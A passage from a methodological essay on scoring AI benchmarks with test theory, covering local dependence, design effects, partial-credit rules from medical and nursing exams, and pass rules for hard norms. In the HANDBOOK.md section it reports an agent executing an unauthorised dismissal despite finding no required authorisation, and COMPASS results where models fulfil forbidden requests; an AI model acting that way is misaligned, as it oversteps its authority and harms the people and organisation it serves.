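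This restriction matters for AI responses because a rambling reply will probably break the word limit but may still be in the right language. In Cong and colleagues' formula, a bad response lowers the log-odds of passing each check by the same amount. A bifactor model can give the word limit a steep slope and the language rule a slope near zero. It can also give slopes with opposite signs to two conflicting constraints, such as the JSON format and the heading in Anand and Chattaraj's example, whereas the simpler model's shared term can only make checks in a response more likely to pass or fail together.

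This flexibility requires estimating at least one more number per item, and reliable estimates need many test-takers. *A General Bayesian Model for Testlets* (Wang, Bradlow and Wainer, 2002) also extended the testlet response model to items with several score levels, so the model could handle a rubric with partial credit.

These statistical models keep the items separate, but they can still hide how often an AI model follows a particular norm. For example, Models C and D break the same number of constraints, but C states a dose three times as often. The Rasch model gives test-takers with the same total on the same items the same ability estimate, so it would predict the same rate of stating a dose for C and D. Adding a testlet term for each reply doesn't change this much, because the term raises or lowers the chance of passing every check in that reply together.

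### How much information do 10,000 checks carry?

For a benchmark with a single verdict on each constraint, a simpler calculation shows how much dependence matters. Let each of the $m$ checks in a response have variance $v$, and let every pair have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum is

$$mv+m(m-1)\rho v=mv\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

If the checks were independent, the variance of the total would be $mv$, so dependence multiplies it by $1+(m-1)\rho$. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and they use it when they interview several people from the same household or village.

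Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 checks, about seven per response, with $\rho=0.3$. The design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8, so the pooled score is only as precise as one from about 3,600 independent checks (10,000 / 2.8).

| Correlation within a response | Equivalent independent checks, 7 per response | Equivalent independent checks, 20 per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.067 | 7,100 | 4,400 |
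| 0.15 | 5,300 | 2,600 |
| 0.3 | 3,600 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 500 |

The second row uses the average phi from Vasileva's study. Even a correlation this weak removes more than half of the information when each response has 20 checks. Sideridis (2011) explains in *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability* that treating positively related items as independent greatly overstates the information they give about the test-taker.

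If one model scores 80% on these 10,000 checks and another scores 81.5% on a separate set of the same size, the difference is 2.7 standard errors under independence. Most researchers would call that statistically significant. With a design effect of 2.8 for both models, it is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. (If both models answer the same requests, comparing them request by request may give a more precise result.)

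The loss is larger when the number of checks varies between responses. If half of the responses have one check and half have 13, the average is still seven, but most of the checks are in the responses with 13. One then has to replace $m$ with the sum of the squared numbers of checks divided by the sum of the numbers, which is (1² + 13²)/(1 + 13), or about 12.1. The design effect rises to 4.3, and the 10,000 checks carry as much information as about 2,300 independent ones.

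A strict score avoids this mistake because it gives only one verdict per response, or about 1,430 verdicts in the main example. But it discards the pattern of failures. Seven checks can have 128 combinations of passes and fails, and a strict score treats 127 of them as the same failure.

Testers can avoid overcounting without losing the pattern by keeping the per-constraint score and calculating its margin of error from how much results vary between whole responses. This doesn't require estimating $\rho$. The compliance rate for a single norm usually needs no correction for dependence within a response, because each response gives only one verdict on that norm. For the pharmacy's dose rule, 1,430 separate replies give 1,430 verdicts, however strongly the rule is related to the word limit.

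### Who counts as the test-taker?

Research on AI benchmarks often treats each AI model as a test-taker. Li, Tang and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026), with about 3,500 to 4,700 models on each of five benchmarks, including school science questions and mathematical word problems. The mean Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011, and only 0.2% to 2.1% of question pairs exceeded the adjusted threshold of 0.20. They suggest that shared templates or topics explain the high values in those pairs.

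This is good evidence that local independence holds fairly well for separate questions, but each of these questions gets its own answer, so it isn't evidence about constraints in one response. The study's adaptive test chooses questions for each model in turn and can stop after as few as 30, once the estimated error is small enough. If the chosen questions were strongly dependent, that estimate would be too low and the test would stop too early.

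Some researchers use the same statistics to find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists local independence among the assumptions behind two of these statistics, one of which is the correlation between an item and the total score. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found wrong answers carried over from earlier benchmarks into later ones, sometimes into many variants of the same question. Models are likely to pass or fail such variants together.

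Test-takers can be near-duplicates too, since two models that share most of their training may give almost the same answers. A panel of thousands of models can therefore contain far fewer independent ones. Land and Bikel limited this duplication by choosing 114 models whose results all had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

A more common problem for rubrics is having too few models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use item response theory to choose a small set of criteria that ranks AI systems almost as well as a much larger one. On one set of financial tasks, they needed 49 criteria to reach their target, compared with 131 chosen at random. Their method gives each criterion an amount of information,

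$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2P_j(\theta)\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big),$$

where $a_j$ is how sharply the criterion separates strong systems from weak ones. It then adds up these amounts and takes one divided by the square root of the total as the standard error of a system's ability.

Adding up the information from each check is valid only under local independence. If a rubric had just two criteria, "avoids jargon" and "uses everyday words", and their verdicts always agreed, the second would add no information. Adding them up would still count both, making the standard error 29% too small.

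Chen and colleagues acknowledge that criteria on the same output may remain dependent after accounting for ability. They suggest Q3 as an appropriate check and refitting the model for dependent items, but leave both to future work. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the criteria within each request. This doesn't capture variation between outputs, so their intervals may be too narrow for predicting how a system would do on new outputs.

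Running Q3 on their systems would have given little evidence of dependence either way, because five of their six datasets cover only 15 or six systems. When there is no real dependence, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 with 15 test-takers and about 0.45 with six, so a threshold of 0.20 can't reliably separate dependence from chance. Cong and colleagues also had few test-takers, 17 models that graded pupils' short science answers. Splitting the pupils' answers at random gave almost the same ability estimates for the models, with correlations above 0.99. Splitting the models instead gave less stable estimates of how hard each answer was to grade, with correlations of about 0.79.

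Cong and colleagues included testlet terms because several of the pupils' answers belonged to the same question. However, they set in advance how strongly to pull these terms towards zero, so the fit isn't a free estimate of how strong the dependence was. Their setting is equivalent to assuming a variance of 0.2, which would give two checks with 50% pass rates a correlation of only about 0.05.

### Responses as test-takers

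Researchers can work around the shortage of AI models by sampling many responses to each request and treating each response as a test-taker. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* does this with 48 responses per request. In the item response model, $\theta$ then stands for the quality of a single response instead of the ability of an AI model.

The paper adapts Q3 to such small samples in two ways. To test a pair of criteria, it estimates a response's quality using only the other criteria. This removes the usual negative bias but creates a positive one, because any error in the quality estimate affects both residuals. The researchers therefore simulate ten sets of verdicts per request in which local independence holds exactly, and run the same procedure on them for comparison.

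The mean Q3 over four datasets was 0.045, below the 0.061 in the simulations, so there was no general excess of positive dependence. But about 14% of pairs crossed a threshold that 5% should cross under local independence. More than half of those pairs had negative values, meaning the two criteria were less correlated than the model predicted.

Among the pairs with the most similar text, 18.5% were more strongly related than the threshold allowed, compared with 11.2% in the simulations. Among the least similar pairs, both figures were 3.7%. Rubric writers could therefore look for overlapping criteria by comparing wording before they collect any verdicts.

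These results don't mean that constraints fail independently for a given AI model. A refusal will have a very low estimated quality, so the fitted model already predicts that most of its checks will fail. The quality term includes shared causes like this, so Q3 doesn't detect them. In these datasets, quality explained between 73% and 85% of the association between pairs of verdicts. A tester calculating the margin of error for an AI model's pooled score has to include that association, because quality also varies from one response to the next.

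Sampling several responses per request also makes it possible to split the testlet term:

$$P(x_{irsj}=1)=\sigma\big(\theta_i-b_j+v_{ir}+w_{irs}\big).$$

Here $v_{ir}$ is how much better or worse model $i$ consistently does on request $r$, and $w_{irs}$ is the part specific to response $s$. Pupils usually read each passage only once, so a school test can't separate the two. If an AI model fails because of $w_{irs}$, a second attempt may well succeed, but if it fails because of $v_{ir}$, the second attempt will probably fail too.

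More samples of the same requests are no substitute for new requests, however. Suppose a benchmark gets its 10,000 checks from about 143 requests with ten responses each, instead of 1,430 requests with one. Let the correlation be 0.3 within a response and 0.1 between different responses to the same request. The design effect becomes

$$1+6\times0.3+63\times0.1=9.1,$$

because each check shares its response with six others and its request with 63 more. The 10,000 checks then carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones for predicting how the model will do on new requests.

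### When the test-taker writes the passage

A testlet model rightly keeps knowledge of bees out of the ability estimate, because a reading test is supposed to measure reading. But an AI model's tendency to get whole responses wrong is part of the behaviour that a benchmark should measure. If a tester removed that tendency and reported only $\theta$, a model that occasionally refuses outright could look much like one that makes scattered small errors, although the pharmacy's customers would experience the two very differently.

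One failure can also directly cause another, as when a long reply reaches its maximum length before giving the phone number. A shared term may then be the wrong description of how failures arise. In a study of 94 students who solved Chinese tangram puzzles, Sideridis used a model with a direct link between two items. Adding a term for the interaction between the fourth and fifth puzzles lowered the estimated difficulty of the fifth.

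For the pharmacy, a direct link would mean that overlong replies cause some of the missing phone numbers. A tester could check this by asking for the phone number at the start of the reply. If the number is then almost never missing, the assistant didn't have a separate problem with phone numbers, and shortening its replies would have fixed both failures.

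## What does all-or-nothing scoring cost in precision?

A strict score records only whether the pharmacy's total, which can range from 0 to 4, reaches 4. Examiners also have to choose between a strict score and a total when an exam question has several parts, and they can mark the same answers under different rules to see how much precision each rule loses.

Many medical schools use multiple true-false questions, in which candidates decide whether each of several statements is true. In *Multiple true-false items*, Lahner, Lorwald and colleagues (2018) analysed 998 four-statement questions of this type from 37 medical exams. They compared three marking rules. The all-or-nothing rule gives a point only if all four decisions are right. The half-credit rule also gives half a point for three right decisions, and the per-statement rule gives a quarter of a point for each right decision. The exams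 also had 2,163 multiple-choice questions with a single best answer.

| | All or nothing | Half credit | Per statement | Ordinary multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reliability | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Questions needed for a reliability of 0.80 | 103 | 75 | 74 | 87 |
| Discrimination (how well a question separates strong from weak candidates) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average score | 50% | 66% | 82% | 73% |

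An exam needs 39% more questions to reach a reliability of 0.80 under the all-or-nothing rule than under the per-statement rule. With all-or-nothing scoring, it also needs more questions than an ordinary multiple-choice exam, even though each true-false question requires four decisions instead of one.

Candidates got all four decisions right in 50% of their answers. Giving half credit for getting exactly three right raises the average score to 66%, so they must have done so in another 32% of answers. The remaining 18% had two or fewer right. All-or-nothing scoring gives zero both to the answers with three right and to those with two or fewer.

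The half-credit rule gives the same score for zero, one or two right decisions, yet it was as reliable as the per-statement rule. This is probably because a candidate who guesses gets two out of four right on average, so differences at the bottom of the scale depend largely on luck.

A reliability coefficient for a whole exam doesn't show how precise the scores are at the pass mark, where errors matter most. *Influence of Different Scoring Algorithms for Multiple True-False Items*, a 2018 summary of a doctoral thesis, compared scoring rules at that point and found that the half-credit rule gave a low error of measurement and left the fewest candidates with ambiguous results. However, the question writers worked with that rule in mind, so the comparison may favour it.

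### Studies that found no significant difference

The evidence against strict marking isn't unanimous. Tsai and Suen (1993), in *A Brief Report on a Comparison of Six Scoring Methods*, found no statistically significant differences in reliability or discrimination between six rules for scoring multiple true-false questions. They concluded there was too little evidence to prefer any of the six for ranking candidates. Because the rules produced different average scores, Tsai and Suen advised examiners to consider the rule when setting a pass mark.

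Doğan and Karakaya (2025), in *The Comparison of Methods in Multiple Response Item Type Scoring*, applied eight scoring rules to a mathematics test and a Turkish test for eighth-grade pupils. The all-or-nothing rule had the lowest reliability on both tests, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.70 in Turkish, compared with 0.84 and 0.78 for the best rules. Doğan and Karakaya report that these differences weren't significant, but their calculation treats the two coefficients for each test as if they came from different pupils. The same 263 pupils actually produced both mathematics coefficients, and the same 277 produced both Turkish ones. A calculation that accounted for this would probably have been better at detecting a difference.

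The gaps are also about as large as the one in the medical exams. To raise a test's reliability from $r$ to $R$ by adding similar questions, one has to multiply its length by

$$\frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}.$$

By this formula, the strict version would need 31% more questions in mathematics and 52% more in Turkish to match the best rule.

The loss can be much larger. Clyne (2015), in *The Effects of Different Scoring Methodologies on Item and Test Characteristics*, studied multi-part computer-based questions on five forms of two vocational tests. One form had 15 of these questions, worth 74 points in total. On the multi-part questions alone, reliability across the five forms ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 with strict marking and from 0.91 to 0.95 with partial credit. The strict versions would need between 1.2 and 5.6 times as many questions to be as reliable as the partial-credit versions. On the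 complete tests, which also had ordinary questions, partial credit raised reliability by at most 0.012.

This suggests that strict marking usually lowers reliability somewhat, by an amount that depends on how much of the test consists of multi-part questions. *Combining classical test theory and item response theory* (2003) points out that reliability depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions.

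### Why merging levels loses information

Item response theory expresses precision as information, which Chen and colleagues sum over rubric criteria. A test with four times the information has half the standard error.

In the partial credit model from the previous section, the information in a question is the variance of the scores that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ could get on it:

$$I(\theta)=\sum_{x=0}^{m}x^2P(X=x)-\mu^2,\qquad \mu=\sum_{x=0}^{m}x\,P(X=x).$$

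Here $X$ is the total for the question, $m$ is the maximum, and $\mu$ is the average total at that ability. In this model, the variance is also the rate at which the average total rises with ability. If it's close to zero, slightly stronger test-takers get almost the same total as slightly weaker ones, so the question can't separate them.

Strict marking merges all the levels below the maximum. If $S$ is the chance of getting the maximum, the information lost is

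$$I_{\text{full}}-I_{\text{strict}}=(1-S)\,\mathrm{Var}(X\mid X<m).$$

The loss from all-or-nothing scoring equals the share of failed responses multiplied by the variance of their total scores. If every failed response had the same total, nothing would be lost. The loss is large when many responses fail and some come much closer to passing than others.

In an example from the previous section, a model had a 20% chance of each total from 0 to 4, so the totals have a variance of 2. The 80% of replies that fail have totals of 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1.25. Strict marking gives all of these replies the same score, so it loses 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 of the original variance of 2, or half of the information.

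If a response has $k$ equally hard checks and failures are independent, there is a simpler formula for the share of information that strict marking keeps. With a probability $p$ of passing each check, the share is

$$\frac{k\,p^{k-1}(1-p)}{1-p^k}.$$

| Chance of passing each check | 4 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| 70% | 54% | 12% | 1% |
| 80% | 69% | 30% | 6% |
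| 90% | 85% | 59% | 31% |
| 95% | 92% | 79% | 59% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 91% |

An all-or-nothing score is almost useless for comparing weak models on long lists of constraints, because nearly all their responses fail. It works well for strong models, whose few failed responses mostly break a single constraint.

Strict marking also changes which test-takers a question measures best. Four equally hard checks give the most information about test-takers who pass each check half the time if the checks are marked separately, but about those who pass each check about 74% of the time if they are marked strictly. The second group is roughly one logit higher on the ability scale.

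The exam data show signs of this. Clyne found that strict marking gave more information about high-ability test-takers on one form's multi-part questions, although partial credit gave the most overall. Doğan and Karakaya found that strict marking discriminated slightly better than the other rules on easy questions, which most pupils are likely to get nearly or completely right.

### The US nursing exam

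The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, used to mark every question as right or wrong, but since April 2023 it has given partial credit on many questions with several parts. Phil Dickison was chief operating officer of the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which develops the exam. Dickison (2021), in *Next Generation NCLEX (NGN) Forum Video Transcript*, explained that right-or-wrong scoring had worked well for questions with four to six options but was harder to defend, both as fair measurement and legally, for a grid with 15 possible responses. If a candidate made each of 15 decisions correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole grid would be right only 46% of the time.

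The new exam uses three partial-credit rules, which Dickison, in *Next Generation NCLEX Update*, illustrates with geography questions.

The 0/1 rule gives a point for each right choice and takes nothing away for wrong ones. Suppose a question asks which three of France, Mexico, Canada, New Zealand and the United States are in North America. A candidate who chooses France, Mexico and Canada gets 2 points out of 3. The exam uses this rule when candidates must choose a fixed number of options.

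If a question instead asks candidates to select all that apply, the 0/1 rule would give full marks to anyone who ticked every box. The plus/minus rule prevents this by taking away a point for each wrong choice. Choosing France, Mexico and Canada now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and ticking all five countries earns 3 − 2 = 1. Williams and Betts explain in *Future Enhancement* that a total below zero counts as zero, so one right choice and two wrong ones earn nothing. They also announced that the Canadian practical-nurse exam would move to partial credit from January 2026.

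Rationale scoring gives credit only when linked answers are both right. Suppose, for example, that candidates complete two sentences of the form "The capital of … is …" by choosing from a list of names. A candidate who writes "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Egypt is Japan" gets 1 point for the first and none for the second. Egypt earns nothing on its own because it is neither right nor wrong until the candidate names a capital.

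In a nursing question, the linked answers might be a patient's most serious risk and the finding that supports it. A candidate who picks the right risk but the wrong finding may have guessed. Some questions link two actions to one reason, and candidates who get the reason wrong receive no credit for either action. ComplexBench has a similar dependency rule, under which a check counts only if the checks it depends on also pass.

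Rationale scoring therefore keeps the "all" requirement within each linked group but drops it between groups. The candidate who makes the mistake about Egypt still gets the point for France. If the pharmacy's assistant had to name the nearest branch and give its phone number, scoring those two constraints together would make sense, because another branch's number is of little use to the parent. There's no such reason to link the phone number to the word limit.

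Dickison reported that partial credit in the exam's case studies gave three to four times as much information per question as the existing exam. However, this compares new questions with old ones, not two ways of marking the same questions, so the marking rule may account for only part of the gain. Multi-part questions can also take longer to answer. If one takes twice as long as an ordinary question, it gives only 1.5 to two times as much information per minute.

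NCLEX also uses information to set the length of each candidate's exam. Candidates clearly above or below the pass mark can finish after 70 scored questions, while those close to it may need up to 135. According to Campaign for Action (2023), the average for registered nurses in the first months of the new exam was 102.

### Guessing and headroom

An advantage of strict marking is that it gives little reward for guessing. If each question has four true-false statements, someone who guesses on all of them will average 50% under the per-statement rule, 19% under the half-credit rule and 6% under the all-or-nothing rule.

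Guessing also reduces how much a candidate needs to know to pass. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, point out that candidates can reach a 60% pass mark on five-option multiple-choice questions by knowing only half the answers. They can expect to guess a fifth of the other half correctly, which adds the remaining 10 percentage points.

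The effect is larger when questions have several parts. Suppose a candidate knows a random share of the statements on a true-false exam and guesses the rest. To average 60%, the candidate has to know 20% of the statements under the per-statement rule, 58% under the half-credit rule and 76% under the all-or-nothing rule. An examiner who changed the rule but kept the same pass mark would set a very different standard. This could easily cause confusion in Germany, where *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations* found that dental schools had no common rule for marking such questions.

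Strict marking also leaves more room for scores to rise. Kanzow and colleagues applied 41 scoring rules to answers from a German dental school's exams. On the multiple true-false questions, the average score was 51% under the all-or-nothing rule and 86% under the per-statement rule. When most AI models score above 95% per constraint, a strict score can make the differences between them easier to see.

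All-or-nothing scoring can widen the gap between two models without making it easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose two models each write 500 replies with ten constraints per reply, and one meets each constraint 99% of the time and the other 99.5%. If failures are independent, the per-constraint scores differ by 0.5 points and the all-or-nothing scores by 4.7 points. Both differences are about 2.9 standard errors, because all-or-nothing scoring increases the random error by about the same factor as the gap.

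Strict scoring also doesn't remove the problem of measuring test-takers precisely near the top of a scale. In *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams*, Lahner, Schauber and colleagues (2020) used item response theory to estimate reliability at each score level in 32 Swiss exams. Reliability was 0.89 for candidates with about 50% correct, but only 0.58 for those with 95% correct. Classical test theory gave the opposite pattern, with a reliability of 0.96 at 95% correct.

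The two theories disagree because they measure error on different scales. If a model passes 99% of 500 independent checks, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a model that passes half of them. On the ability scale, the standard errors are 0.45 and 0.09 logits, respectively. A score near 100% can't vary by many points, but a small change in it can reflect a large change in ability. Going from 98% to 99%, for example, halves the number of failures.

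### What carries over to AI models

The loss from merging levels follows from the arithmetic, so it affects AI benchmarks as it does any other test, but its size depends on the benchmark. IFEval's requests have few constraints, so its strict score probably loses little precision. In Vasileva's study, the average strict score with twelve constraints was close to zero, so it can hardly separate the weaker models, even if some meet far more constraints than others.

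All-or-nothing scoring of AI models may lose somewhat less information than the table of independent checks suggests, because a model's failures often coincide. If a refusal breaks nearly every constraint, counting the broken constraints adds little to knowing that the reply failed.

We can't infer from the exam results how many more requests an AI benchmark needs, because AI models may vary far more than medical students who have all passed the same earlier exams. People testing AI models can also collect more responses without worrying about fatigue, or recover the lost information without further testing by publishing any per-constraint verdicts they already have.

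Models can keep a constraint without trying, although they don't guess the way candidates do on true-false statements. An empty reply to the parent of the fourteen-month-old would be under 80 words, contain no jargon and state no dose. It would keep three of the pharmacy's four constraints, for a per-constraint score of 75% and a strict score of zero.

Testers can measure this effect by sending the same request without the constraint. Suppose 80% of replies avoid jargon when the request doesn't mention it, and 90% do when it does. If $g$ is the first rate and $p$ the second, the instruction has removed a share

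$$\frac{p-g}{1-g}=\frac{0.90-0.80}{1-0.80}=50\%$$

of the replies with jargon. This is a better measure of how well the model follows the instruction than the 90%. For the dose rule, though, the pharmacy should still report the uncorrected rate. A child is equally safe from a wrong dose whether the assistant followed the rule or wouldn't have stated a dose anyway.

Plus/minus scoring is relevant to agents because they can usually take any number of actions. T1-Bench ignores extra tool calls, so an agent can pass by making many unnecessary ones, much as a candidate can pass under the 0/1 rule by ticking every box. Subtracting points for unnecessary calls would discourage this, but one point may be far too small a penalty for a harmful call, such as deleting a customer's record without permission.

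Partial credit was designed to measure a general ability more precisely. It adds no information about how often the assistant breaks the dose rule, which a pharmacy may care about more than the total. A pharmacy that doesn't want brevity to make up for a dangerous answer will need a different way to combine the results, however precise the total is.

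## When is it right to demand that every norm hold?

The pharmacy can measure the assistant's compliance with each norm separately, but it must either deploy the assistant or not, so it needs a rule for turning several results into one decision. A conjunctive rule requires the assistant to meet every requirement, while a compensatory rule requires it to reach a certain total, so strength on one requirement can offset weakness on another.

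The exam research on strict marking is about measurement, so it doesn't settle which rule is right for pass-or-fail decisions. A medical school can offer partial credit on every question and still fail any candidate who prescribes a lethal dose.

### The argument for a conjunctive rule

The case for all-or-nothing scoring of safety rules runs roughly like this:

- For some violations, nothing that the model does well elsewhere can make up for the harm.
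- Under a compensatory rule, good performance elsewhere can make up for any violation. A reply can earn back through good formatting what it loses through a forbidden action.
- Therefore, every norm must hold.

The dose rule is a hard norm, meaning that good performance elsewhere can't offset a violation of it. If the assistant tells a parent to give a fourteen-month-old too much syrup, giving the right phone number and using plain language won't make the child any safer.

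A conjunctive rule can set a maximum failure rate for each hard norm instead of demanding perfection. It can therefore allow small risks of serious harm, which people accept all the time. Hospitals use drugs that injure a few patients because the drugs help many more, and a pharmacy might reasonably tolerate one wrong dose in a million conversations. But the rule doesn't allow more wrong doses in return for something unrelated, such as shorter replies.

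The claim about compensatory rules is too strong, because a norm can have a very large weight. Let the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and let a reply pass if its weighted score is at least $T$. A reply that breaks only norm $j$ scores $1-w_j$, so breaking that norm is always fatal if

$$w_j>1-T.$$

With a pass mark of 80%, the pharmacy could protect the dose rule by giving it more than 20% of the weight. But at most four norms can each have more than 20%. A company with 30 hard norms would need a pass mark above 96.7% to protect them all this way.

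The bigger problem is that the conclusion is too broad. The premises are about violations that nothing can offset, and a 90-word reply isn't one of them. They support only the conclusion that every *hard* norm must hold, so the pharmacy can still let its other norms offset each other.

Extending the rule to every norm can give the more dangerous model a higher score. Model B scored higher than Model A on the strict measure, although only Model B stated a dose.

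A separate, practical argument for strict scores is that a single violation can make a response unusable. This argument concerns whether the response works, so it can apply even where no norm is hard.

### Which norms are hard?

Licensing boards have to decide which mistakes are enough to keep someone out of a profession. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker (2012), in *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors*, studied four practical exams for dentists in a group of US states. Most errors in these exams are minor, and a candidate can make several and still pass. A "domain critical error", such as drilling the wrong tooth, fails the candidate outright if at least two of three examiners independently observe it.

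Experts in a field may want to treat every error as critical. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker suggest asking whether a practitioner could correct the error in real life. A dentist can often repair a badly shaped cavity before filling it, but can't restore a healthy tooth after drilling into it. The two use this test to question some of the board's choices. For instance, a dentist who takes an unreadable X-ray could probably take another, if radiation limits allow.

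The pharmacy can use the same test. A parent who doesn't get the phone number can ask for it, but nobody can take back a dose that the child has swallowed. But the answer depends on how the pharmacy uses the assistant. A pharmacist who reads every reply before it goes out can correct a stated dose too. An agent's email can also be corrected while it is a draft, but usually not after it is sent.

Treating every requirement as critical doesn't always fail many people. On the dentists' root-canal exam, the board classed every error as critical, and 99% of about 500 candidates still passed, but they had already passed two rounds of written exams. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainees took a surgical exam with eight stations, each testing a different operation. Nine passed on their total marks, and the same number passed when they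 also had to pass at least half the stations. Only one passed all eight, so requiring a pass at every station would have failed at least six of the seven senior trainees.

### HANDBOOK.md

The tasks in *HANDBOOK.md*, published in July 2026, mix requirements that look hard with others that don't. An agent works in one of ten fictional companies, in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics or medical billing. It has access to the company's files, email and chat, and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each of the 65 tasks has its own version of a handbook, with different rules, such as who may approve an expense, so a model can't rely on having seen the policy before.

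Programs check 824 criteria, or about 13 per task. Of these, 592 concern required outcomes, such as a meeting at the right time. The other 232, or 28%, concern prohibited outcomes, such as sending an insurer a request that the handbook says to hold. A trial passes only if it meets every criterion.

The researchers ran 30 model configurations four times on each task. Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, passing 36.2% of trials. The best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%.

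Some of the failures are clearly serious. In one task, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately, but the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other people. Surge AI, the company that built the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three trials it examined. In one, the model searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

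### Allowing one failure

The researchers also report how many trials would pass if each were allowed to miss one criterion. The table compares this near-miss score with the score expected if all criteria were equally hard and failed independently.

| Model | Strict score | One failure allowed | Predicted with one failure allowed | Share of failed trials that missed only one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
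| Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting | 21.9% | about 46% | 57% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default | 18.9% | about 41% | 53% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% | 57% | 13% |

The prediction takes two steps. With $n$ criteria, each met with probability $p$, the strict score is $S=p^n$. The chance of missing at most one criterion is

$$p^n+n\,p^{n-1}(1-p).$$

For Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, $S$ is 0.219 and the average $n$ is 12.7, so $p$ is 88.7%. The formula then gives 0.219 + 0.353, or about 57%.

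All three near-miss scores are well below the prediction, so failures must cluster, especially for GPT-5.5. One wrong decision can make an agent fail many criteria. An agent that carries out the unauthorised dismissal also files a ticket, requests final pay, has the employee's access removed and announces the departure. Differences between tasks probably also contribute, because an agent that struggles throughout a task will usually miss more than one criterion.

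Bunching also changes how the models compare. Claude Opus 4.8 in its default setting has a lower strict score than GPT-5.5 but a near-miss score about 9 points higher. With only 65 tasks, chance could account for small gaps in the ranking. Claude's higher near-miss score also doesn't mean that its failures were less harmful, because that score treats all criteria alike.

Allowing one failed criterion can be misleading. In one task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already has 283 events. The rubric has a criterion for each interview and another that requires exactly 286 events at the end. An agent that forgets one interview breaks two criteria and fails, while an agent that schedules all three correctly but also sends an unauthorised email breaks only one and passes. Grouping linked checks, as rationale scoring does in the US nursing exam, would fix the double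 counting but still wouldn't distinguish a harmless slip from an unauthorised email.

### Is the missed criterion usually a control?

The researchers defend strict grading by arguing that "a workflow with one violated control is not a mostly-correct workflow". They use "control" to mean something like an approval requirement, a reason to stop, or a limit on what the agent may touch. They write that the criterion an agent misses is "frequently" a control rather than a matter of polish.

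The researchers don't report how often near-miss trials failed on prohibited outcomes. If these trials missed criteria at random, about 28% of the misses would be on prohibited outcomes, and "frequently" could describe that figure or a much higher one. Seven of the 65 tasks have no checks for prohibited outcomes. The software records a verdict on every criterion, so the researchers could count the near misses by type fairly easily.

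A count by type would still be only approximate. The check for 286 calendar events is in the prohibited category, but an agent can fail it by forgetting a meeting, and some required outcomes, such as assigning an exception ticket to the designated deputy, may well be controls. Someone would have to read the criteria and mark the ones whose violation does harm the company couldn't correct.

Without that count, the defence justifies strict grading for the controls but not for the whole rubric. Surge AI itself requires only 95% of the rubric for a set of tax assignments also listed on the benchmark's web page, *HANDBOOK.md Agents*. If the criteria have equal weight, an attempt graded on 20 of them can miss any one and still pass, whether the miss is a typing error or an undeclared account. A better compromise would be to allow a few misses but none on a control.

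### An average over requests

Under a strict score, a response passes only if it meets every norm. But the overall score is an average across responses, so good replies to easy requests can still make up for dangerous replies to others.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *COMPASS* how much this can hide. They wrote policies for eight fictional organisations, including a healthcare provider whose assistant may give clinic locations but may not diagnose illnesses or adjust doses. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and other older models, on 5,920 requests. Every reply had to follow the policies, and it also had to be helpful if the request was permitted or refuse if it was forbidden.

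| Type of request | Number of requests | Handled correctly, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 384 | 97.5% to 99.8% |
| Permitted, but looks forbidden | 2,177 | 79.7% to 96.6% |
| Forbidden | 516 | 13.0% to 39.6% |
| Forbidden, but disguised | 2,843 | 3.3% to 20.5% |

For the healthcare provider, GPT-5 handled every straightforward permitted request correctly but refused only one of the 60 straightforward forbidden ones. These refusal rates may somewhat understate the models' compliance, because a reply that sent the user to a doctor without explicitly refusing would count as a failure even if it broke no policy.

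Forbidden requests make up more than half of this test, so a pooled score would be low and might lead someone to investigate. They could be much rarer in everyday use. If one request in 20 were forbidden and none were disguised or misleading, GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, would each handle 95.4% of requests correctly, even though GPT-5 refuses 13% of the forbidden requests and Gemma refuses 40%. Only a separate result for the forbidden requests reveals this difference. A strict score wouldn't, because each reply already gets a single verdict.

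A rule that covered only forbidden requests would have the opposite weakness, because an assistant that refused everything would pass. In the exit-interview task, an agent that did nothing would pass four of the five checks for prohibited outcomes. An all-or-nothing rule for hard norms therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the assistant be useful.

### All-or-none measures in health care

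Doctors have argued about all-or-nothing scoring for 20 years. In 2006, Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that hospitals count a patient's care as a success only if the patient received every element of care they needed. Two readers wrote in to object, and Nolan and Berwick answered them in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality—Reply*.

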